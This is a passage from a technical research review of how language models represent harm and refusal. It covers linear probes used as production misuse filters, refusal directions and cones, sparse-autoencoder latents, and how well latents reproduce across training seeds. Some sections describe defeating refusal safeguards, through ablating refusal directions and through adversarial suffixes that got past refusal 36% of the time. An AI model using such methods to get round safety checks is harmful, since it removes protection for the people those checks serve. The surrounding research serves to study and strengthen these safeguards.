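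The training labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score as the reply is being written. A harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 consecutive tokens and weight each position's error by how harmful the probe considers it:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w \cdot x_{t-k} + b\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t)}{\sum_u \exp(\bar{z}_u)}\;\ell(y, \bar{z}_t)$$

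Here $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\ell$ is the usual classification error. A harmless opening has low scores, so it gets little weight. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, this probe performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Both training changes improved the probe, as did reading all layers instead of a few. The language-model classifiers' verdicts agreed more with each other than with the probe's, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

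Cunningham and colleagues ran the full system on production traffic for a month without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all the target questions. These results are for the combined system on a narrow class of harms. They show that a linear probe is good enough as a first filter, which is an easier task than distinguishing harm from style in general.

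Google DeepMind has also put probes into production to guard against misuse for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that its findings on long prompts and random starts informed that deployment. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a fraction of the cost.

### Better classification without proven separation

No nonlinear or SAE-based probe has been shown to separate harmfulness, refusal and style better than a linear one. Oldfield and colleagues found that polynomial probes classified harmful prompts somewhat better than linear probes, but they did not vary the wording or record whether the models refused. Smith and colleagues came closer to testing the separation by including both innocuous tasks that contain harmful text and harmful requests in disguise. Their linear probe beat the SAE probes with a near-perfect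 score, but the harmful requests inside the jailbreaks kept their original wording, so the probe may have detected that wording rather than harmfulness.

When researchers controlled the wording, a more flexible probe helped little. Wang and colleagues' neural-network probe did no better than their linear probe on harmless requests in harmful phrasing, and Karne's attention probe barely beat the linear probe on indirect requests that the model answered. The attention probe did detect many more of the direct requests that the model answered, which suggests that it depended less on refusal when the request's aim was explicit. But it read every token, while the linear probe read only the last, so the gain may have nothing to do with the shape of the decision boundary.

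Better training data may matter more than a better probe. Training on Karne's balanced rewrites greatly improved a text guard with no change to its architecture. To find out whether nonlinear probes improve on linear ones, researchers could train both on such data and test them on all six mixed combinations of harm, refusal and style.

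## How refusal divides into directions and autoencoder latents

Models may decline a request because it is harmful, asks for something they can't do, or leaves out information needed to answer it. The detectors compared so far treat all refusals as a single category. If each reason has its own internal signal, a "refusal direction" found on harmful requests may not apply to other refusals.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

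Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or at least not simply answer. Six cover safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last set, drawn from XSTest, is another safety set despite its name, "over-refusal", because the prompts to be declined are XSTest's unsafe ones, according to the paper's appendix.

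For each set, they computed a difference in means between 32 of these prompts and 32 harmless ones, at a template token just before the reply. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with a wide range:

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unanswerable questions and unsupported requests | 0.80 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) and unsupported requests | 0.30 |
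| General safety (WildGuardMix) and incomplete questions | 0.13 |
| XSTest and incomplete questions | −0.06 |

Sampling noise can't explain these differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new prompts from the same category, the new direction had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the old one. The directions also fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities or information.

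However, the choice of harmless prompts probably affects the similarities. Nine of the 11 sets took their harmless prompts from WildGuardMix and their prompts to decline from another dataset, so all nine directions may share a component for the difference between datasets. The table of similarities fits this explanation. The five safety directions among the nine have similarities of 0.33 to 0.72 with the four non-safety directions, while the two safety directions that each took both kinds of prompt from a single dataset have similarities of only −0.06 to 0.31. Safety refusals and other refusals may therefore have less in common than the typical figure suggests.

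### The same trade-off along different directions

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models along each direction. They used the 200 test prompts described earlier. At the strength reported in the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. A model that refuses nearly everything can't reveal differences between directions, so the weaker settings in the appendix are more useful:

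| Direction | Strength $\alpha$ | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| Unanswerable questions | 60 | 98% | 71% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| XSTest | 30 | 95% | 65% |

The non-safety directions needed about twice the strength, but they reached much the same combination of refusal and over-refusal. This supports the paper's description of steering as a single control knob, although refusal of harmful prompts was already so close to 100% that small differences would be hard to see. At the weakest steering strength, $\alpha = 10$, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts, compared with 50% without steering. Steering toward refusal should not lower that rate, so the steered and unsteered runs may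 have differed in some other way.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Removing one safety direction from Gemma cut refusals to 15% or less on every safety set, but the model still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety prompts. Those remaining refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

The paper also reports that ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81% of Gemma's refusals of prompts it should decline, 70% of Llama's and 87% of Qwen's, and presents this as evidence of a shared refusal component. The appendix reports much lower averages for the plain mixture over five random draws: 46% for Gemma, 38% for Llama and 35% for Qwen. The 81% and 70% figures match the best draws of a mixture restricted to short questions that the model clearly refused, and the 87% figure matches a direction computed from WildGuardMix alone.

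The choice of prompts made a large difference even within one dataset. Of two directions, each computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless WildGuardMix prompts, one stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals and the other stopped 76%. The different kinds of refusal probably share a component, but its measured size depends heavily on which prompts define it.

### The style of a refusal is not the style of a request

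The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for personal questions replied that it was an AI and not a person. The model said it didn't understand and asked for context when steered along the direction for incomplete questions.

Joad and colleagues measured this by having a language model classify steered replies to 25 harmful prompts per direction. On Gemma, the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person always produced refusals that cited the model's own limits. The direction for incomplete questions led Gemma to call the request unclear in 76% of cases. Most safety directions produced refusals that cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other models. On Llama, the direction for personal questions mostly produced safety refusals,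 and on Qwen, the direction for incomplete questions usually failed to produce a refusal.

"Style" here means the wording and stated reason of the model's reply, not the request style that Karne varied. A blunt request can receive an apologetic refusal. But both kinds of style could affect activations just before the reply, because by then the model has read the request and is about to answer. Researchers could separate the two effects by rewording the request while the refusal stays the same, or by instructing the model to refuse the same request in different tones.

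### Comparing refusals with harm held fixed

In an appendix, Joad and colleagues also computed directions from pairs of groups that differ in refusal but not in harm, using Gemma and the same token as before.

The two new comparisons, refused minus answered among harmful prompts and the same among harmless prompts, gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to 0.28. The directions should have matched if refusal had one direction that the model simply added to whatever represents harm. The usual direction, computed from refused harmful and answered harmless prompts, had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the harmful-only direction but about 0.1 with the harmless-only one on the main training data. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and is not a general refusal axis.

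Noise explains little of this, because separate estimates of the harmless-only direction agreed at 0.77. But Joad and colleagues did not control for wording. The model may represent the two kinds of refusal differently, or differences in topic and wording may explain much of the gap.

### Cones of refusal directions

A difference in means yields one direction per pair of prompt sets. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions that control refusal, using gradient descent to adjust a direction until interventions on it had three effects:

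- Ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- Ablating it leaves replies to harmless requests almost unchanged.

They then extended the search to whole regions. Starting with $N$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other, they trained the set so that every mixture with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

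$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is a cone, which for $N = 2$ is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against the others. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

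Two perpendicular unit directions $r$ and $v$ are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer, but a later layer can use the component along $v$ to compute what it adds along $r$. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along $r$ and 3 along $v$, and the next layer adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)\,r$. The component along $r$ normally rises to 4, but it stays at 1 if $v$ is ablated first.

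Wollschläger and colleagues observed such effects when they trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and ablated each direction in turn. Ablating either one made the activations in later layers point less strongly along the other. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

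Adding this criterion to the training objective still produced several directions that controlled refusal, although each additional one worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together stopped more refusals than ablating any one alone, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Nonsense suffixes trained to suppress one of these directions through the prompt alone got past the model's refusal 36% of the time. The direction therefore responds to input text, and its effect on refusal is not limited to direct interventions.

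These results are good evidence that refusal depends on more than one direction, but they don't show what each direction represents. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions toward the same target replies, generated with the difference in means. Ablating a direction could stop a refusal by removing the information that a request is harmful, by blocking the decision to refuse or by suppressing the words of a refusal, and the success rate would look the same in each case.

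### Scoring autoencoder latents

SAE latents might show what the directions have in common. To find latents related to refusal, Joad and colleagues gave each latent $j$ a separation score:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused harmful}) - f_j(\text{answered harmless})$$

Here $f_j$ is the firing rate, the share of prompts in the group on which the latent's value is above zero. If a latent is active on 45 of 50 refused harmful prompts and 5 of 50 answered harmless ones, its score is

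$$\Delta_j = \frac{45}{50} - \frac{5}{50} = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

The score doesn't depend on how strongly a latent is active, so a latent that is weakly active on every harmless prompt and strongly active on every harmful one scores 0.

A high score doesn't identify the concept either. Suppose that all the refused harmful prompts are blunt and all the answered harmless ones are gentle. Take three invented latents, one each for harm, refusal and blunt wording, that are active on 90% of prompts with their property and 10% of prompts without it. All three score 0.8. Comparing the refused, blunt, harmful prompts with other groups tells them apart:

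| Comparison group | Harm latent | Refusal latent | Bluntness latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answered, gentle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harmful, answered, blunt | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused, blunt | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, refused, gentle | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Each of the last three groups differs from the reference group in only one property. A latent that activates only when all three properties are present would score 0.8 in every row, so a high score in one of these rows points to a single property only if the other two scores are low. Testing the remaining combinations of properties would reveal latents that depend on other mixtures of them.

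Joad and colleagues wanted to exclude cases where the model behaved abnormally, so their ranking left out harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused. Their non-safety sets partly make up for this. A latent that scores highly for both hate speech and incomplete questions can't be detecting only harm, because the incomplete questions are harmless.

### A shared core and a specialised tail

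For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE at each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B and kept the top 1,000. Any two kinds shared 731 to 977 of these latents, compared with about 61 expected by chance. They describe a core of latents shared by all 11 kinds and a tail of latents specific to a domain or refusal style, such as legal disclaimers or short replies saying that the request is unclear.

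The reported size of the core can't be right. The paper reports 878 to 893 latents common to all 11 lists, depending on the layer. A latent in all 11 lists must also be in any two of them, so the core can't be larger than the smallest overlap between two lists, which is 731 to 787 latents.

Even this lower figure may be inflated. The score uses one token per prompt, and few latents are active on that token, so fewer than 1,000 may have scored above zero. Latents tied at zero would then fill the rest of each list, possibly the same ones every time.

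The evidence from the highest-ranked latents doesn't have this problem. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues averaged the decoder vectors of the top ten latents and steered Gemma with the average. At the strongest setting, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones, much as it did when steered along the original directions. Random latents had much weaker effects. The summed contributions of the top refusal latents also had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original directions. Different mixtures of a partly shared set of latents could therefore produce directions that look different but have similar effects.

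The meaning of the shared latents is less clear. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each latent based on the 20 prompts that activated it most. It labeled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts but "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on unsupported requests. They interpret this as evidence that the latent responds to several unrelated things. But GPT-4 saw only the prompts, not the model's replies, so it would have labeled a refusal latent by whatever topic the refused prompts shared. The changing labels could therefore mean that the latent tracks refusal itself.

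### When the selected latents track something else

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) shows how selecting latents by score can go wrong. The project was built in one hackathon weekend and used SAE latents to check whether a model's internal state matched its refusals of dangerous biology requests. DeLeeuw sorted latents into five categories, including hazardous content and refusal, by how strongly their activity differed between high-risk and low-risk prompts. On inspection, many of the top latents represented general technical and governance vocabulary.

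The refusal category had the same problem. In a follow-up with 100 prompts per risk level, Gemma 2 2B answered 84 benign biology prompts, 76 dual-use prompts and 33 hazardous ones. The project flagged 82, 76 and 33 prompts respectively as having active "refusal" latents despite an answer. If the flag was applied only to answers, as its name implies, these latents were active in nearly every answer. DeLeeuw suggests the latents may detect biology rather than hazard.

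*BioRefusalAudit* combines the categories into a divergence score:

$$D = 1 - \cos(f,\, T^{\top} s)$$

Here $f$ holds the activity of the five latent categories, $s$ describes the reply (such as "refuse" or "comply"), and the matrix $T$ maps between the two. On Gemma 4, the score $D$ separated answers from refusals without overlap, averaging 0.896 for answers and 0.249 for refusals. But the reply's label is an input to the score, so $D$ would take one value for answers and another for refusals even if $f$ were the same for every prompt. The scores varied by only 0.001 to 0.004 within each group, which suggests that $f$ was nearly the same for every prompt.

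A more systematic study found that latents chosen for harm can predict a lower chance of refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) selected 75 latents in Llama 3.2 3B whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted a linear model to predict from these latents how likely Llama was to begin its reply with "I can't". Nearly all the largest weights were negative and belonged to latents active on harmful content. Some of these latents responded to requests to stereotype religious or ethnic groups, which Llama often answered.

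The linear model was only moderately accurate. On a set of harmful prompts, half of which were refused, it classified 64% correctly. Still, its tests on harmful prompts alone held harm roughly constant, so they are better suited to finding refusal latents than the usual comparison of harmful and harmless prompts.

### SAE studies that vary more than one property

No published SAE study appears to have scored latents on every combination of harm, refusal and request style, though some studies cover some of these combinations.

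In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that had a large estimated effect on refusal, separately for each of seven categories of harmful request. They classed the latents common to all seven categories as refusal latents and the others as harm latents. Suppressing the harm latents weakened the refusal latents, which is consistent with harm latents feeding into refusal latents. But because every category was harmful, a latent for harm in general, or for the imperative phrasing of such requests, could also have been classed as a refusal latent.

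They also studied harmful requests written to look innocent, which GPT-4o rewrote to state their aim openly. The table gives the average fall in latent activation from an open version that the model refused to the disguised version:

| Disguised version | Gemma, refusal latents | Gemma, harm latents | Llama, refusal latents | Llama, harm latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
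| Model refused | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

In the second row, the wording changed but the model still refused, and the refusal latents changed little. They fell much more when the model answered the disguised requests, so they track the model's behaviour better than they track the wording. The harm latents in Gemma tracked both. However, the two rows contain different requests, and the comparison includes no harmless ones.

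Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, came closest to a full design. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones that sound harmful, in eight grammatical forms, such as a command, a past-tense question and a conditional. Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands but answered 24 of the harmful conditionals. It refused 25 of the harmless commands and 8 of the harmless conditionals.

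To find the cause, Klerings and colleagues looked for early-layer latents that would strengthen the refusal direction and were more active on commands than on conditionals. They compared activity on commands and conditionals using a separate set of sentences, so the selection did not depend on a difference in harm. The strongest candidate was a latent labelled as responding to imperative verbs. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form, but only 49% to 66% of the harmless ones. Amplifying random latents to the same strength made it refuse 18% of the harmful requests.

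A latent for request style can therefore influence refusal, and its effect depends partly on whether the request is harmful. Klerings and colleagues did not look for a corresponding latent for harm or compare latents across all their groups. They could do both with their existing prompts, which include harmful and harmless requests in every form, and with the model responses they recorded for each.

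Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, changed the stated purpose of a question instead of its grammar. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48% when each question followed a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They call this effect "harm pressure" and describe their analysis as preliminary.

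The study used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained on several layers at once. A feature for correct answers usually remained more active on the right option, so the model evidently still represented which answer was correct. Some features detected harmful phrases, and a separate refusal feature was active when the model declined a harmful request and offered an alternative. Together, these features reduced the attention that the model paid to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, but suppressing the identified harm feature did not reliably restore it.

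This is evidence that a production model has separate features for harm and refusal, but it doesn't distinguish harm from request style. The added statement makes the request harmful and also makes the request's aim explicit, so the "harm detection" features could be responding to either.

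## Autoencoders retrained with different random seeds

If a refusal latent doesn't reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random starting point (seed), it may reflect that training run more than the language model.

No published study appears to have retrained SAEs to check whether refusal or harm latents reappear. The available evidence covers latents in general, mostly in models without chat training, so applying it to safety latents is an extrapolation. This evidence also doesn't show whether researchers would pick the same latents with a different sample of prompts.

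### Matching latents from two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 512 in one run need not correspond to latent 512 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and count a pair as a match at 0.7 or above, an angle of at most 46 degrees. Chance matches at that level are very unlikely, because two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

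The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other run, so two latents can share a partner. One-to-one assignment forbids sharing and looks for the pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example:

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
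| Latent A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which gives a total similarity of 1.65, compared with 1.10 for the other possible pairing. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters little on real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods gave matched sets with an overlap of about 98%.

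Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, condense the comparison into one number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $m$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one assignments. Despite its name, the score compares decoder vectors and does not use correlations between activations. It also ignores sign, so a latent and its exact opposite count as a perfect match even though they push the activation in opposite directions. A PW-MCC of 0.8 is an average similarity and does not mean that 80% of latents have a match.

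Another approach compares when latents are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure this as

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k'^2]}}$$

where $f_j$ and $f'_k$ are the values of a latent from each run and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over text. The result is 0 if the two are never active together and 1 if their values are always proportional.

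They then use optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's energy, meaning its average squared value. The method looks for a plan $P$ that moves all the weight from run A to run B and minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk} \cdot 2(1 - \rho_{jk})$$

plus a small term that spreads the weight out. Here $P_{jk}$ is the weight that moves from latent $j$ to latent $k$.

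Unlike one-to-one assignment, this method can represent a latent that splits. Suppose run A has one latent for threats, while run B has one for threats in text messages, with 70% of the energy, and another for all other threats, with 30%. One-to-one assignment can match the run A latent to only one of the run B latents, but the transport plan divides that latent's weight between them 70 to 30. The activation similarities are $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would also miss the second match.

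### When direction and activity disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues proved by example that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly.

- **Same direction, never active together.** Let every activation be $x = z g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction of length one and $z$ is a varying strength that is sometimes above 2 and sometimes below. One latent has decoder vector $g$ and value $z$ when $z \le 2$, and is otherwise inactive. The other has the same decoder vector and value $z$ when $z > 2$. Together they always rebuild $x$. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.
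- **Perpendicular directions, always active together.** Let $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. One latent has decoder vector $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both have value $z$. They again rebuild $x$ exactly, but now the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

If $g$ stood for harmfulness, the first example would be two latents, one for mildly harmful requests and one for severely harmful ones. A researcher who compared only decoder vectors might treat them as the same latent. The proof shows that neither measure guarantees the other, but not how often they disagree in practice.

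Two latents with nearly parallel decoder vectors can also affect the output differently. For example, decoder vectors proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, have a cosine of $0.99/1.01 \approx 0.98$. But if later layers respond only to $v$, removing one latent changes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often matched latents have the same effect in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed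 when Li shuffled the matches.

Those shares include poor matches, because one-to-one assignment gives every latent a partner. But Li's work also suggests that 0.7 is too lenient a threshold. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the relative squared difference between the two contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. The smallest possible value is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can stay within a quarter only if $c\rho$ is at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 fail this test even if they are always active together. The rule predicted the outcome at the model's output correctly for about 99% of pairs. These were image models, however, and nobody appears to have run the same test on refusal.

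### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, defined shared latents strictly. They matched latents between runs one to one by decoder vector and again by encoder vector, and counted a pair as shared only if both matchings paired the same two latents and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The runs used the same data in the same order.

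Two runs of a TopK SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two runs of an SAE with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%. The share of latents with a counterpart in another run rose slowly as more Pythia runs were added. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Wider dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents were shared on GPT-2, but they used ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

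Latents found in more runs were easier to explain on average, but some that appeared in only one run also had clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. Any single SAE therefore probably lacks some interpretable latents that another run would have found, so failing to find a harm latent in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent harm.

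### Stable and unstable latents in 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Only the starting weights differed. For each latent $i$ in one run, they estimated the chance that it reappears:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{other runs with a decoder cosine of at least } 0.7}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

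This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two figures measure different things because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to match. They also used a smaller model and a dictionary one eighth the size. The figure also depends on the threshold, since fewer latents count as stable when it is raised.

To see which latents matter for the SAE and the model, they set random groups of latents to zero. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they zeroed four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable group was then active more often in total ($4 \times 0.18 = 0.72$ against 0.44), yet zeroing it barely changed the reconstruction. Zeroing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation.

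Unstable latents mostly responded to surface features of the text. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from text that activated it. Among explanations that predicted a latent's activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of these explanations for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

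As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Song and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia 160M, where matched latents that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. In the transport analysis by Suvorikova and colleagues, the latents with the lowest energy accounted for 10% of the total energy but 28% to 40% of the difference between runs.

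### Different latents for the same space

A latent can fail to reappear even when the new dictionary covers the same part of activation space. Suppose that the relevant activations vary in three dimensions. Run A learns the three axes, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and run B learns

$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2), \qquad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2)$$

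Each of these vectors has length one, because $4 + 4 + 1 = 9$, and they are at right angles to each other. The cosine between a vector from run B and an axis is the corresponding coordinate, which is either $2/3 \approx 0.67$ or $-1/3$. No pair reaches 0.7, so the share of matching latents is zero, even though both sets span the whole three-dimensional space.

Run A represents the activation $(1, 4, 1)$ with the latent values 1, 4 and 1. Run B represents it with 3, 3 and 0, since $3b_1 + 3b_2 = (1, 4, 1)$. A probe that adds up the three latent values gets 6 in both runs. So a result about a group of latents could hold in a new run even if none of the individual latents reappears.

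Sparsity normally helps to choose between such descriptions. The activation $(3, 0, 0)$ needs one latent in run A. Run B would need the values 2, −1 and 2, which an SAE with non-negative latents can't produce. If most activations lay along the axes, training would favour run A's directions. The ambiguity persists only where no set of directions fits the data clearly better than the others.

Experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of the unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions (about 59% to 65% of the total) than those of the stable latents (about 80%). The main directions of the unstable set in one run described the unstable sets of other runs almost as well as they described the set they were computed from.

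Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. New runs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, although they say it may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

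### Disagreement about SAE types

The table shows results from Gerasimov and colleagues for different SAE types on GPT-2, at roughly similar numbers of active latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
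|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable here but reconstruct the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK SAEs. But on Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than ReLU and JumpReLU, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80. They averaged over all latents, including many in their ReLU SAE that were rarely active and matched poorly. They also tuned each type's settings to maximize its score. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but no study has tested that directly.

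Song and colleagues support their result with a theorem adapted from earlier work on sparse coding. It implies that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if they reconstruct a rich enough set of examples perfectly and can recover the latent values from the reconstruction. With $m$ latents and $k$ active at once, the set in the theorem has $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples. That is 940,800 for $m = 16$ and $k = 3$, and more than $10^{360}$ for the GPT-2 dictionaries above. The condition is stricter than necessary, since TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly in a small artificial test with only 50,000 examples. Real SAEs also have reconstruction errors, so the theorem can't guarantee that their latents are stable.

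### The most important latents can be the least stable

Gerasimov and colleagues masked random groups of latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) instead ablated latents one at a time and picked the 50 whose removal most worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three Pythia models, about 44 to 48 of those 50 had no match in another run. Among 50 latents chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

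The cause is a small number of extremely large activation values, which appear in many language models and can make a single direction account for more than 90% of the variation in the activations. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction with one latent or with several that only partly point along it, and each run does so differently.

Such latents look important because removing one can badly distort the activation that later layers receive, even though the latent doesn't represent anything in particular. For example, two latents can rebuild an activation of $(100, 0)$ with contributions of $(50, 50)$ and $(50, -50)$. Removing the second leaves $(50, 50)$, which changes the activation's second component from 0 to 50.

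This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues. The latents that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so random masking would rarely include them. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and stability across whole dictionaries.

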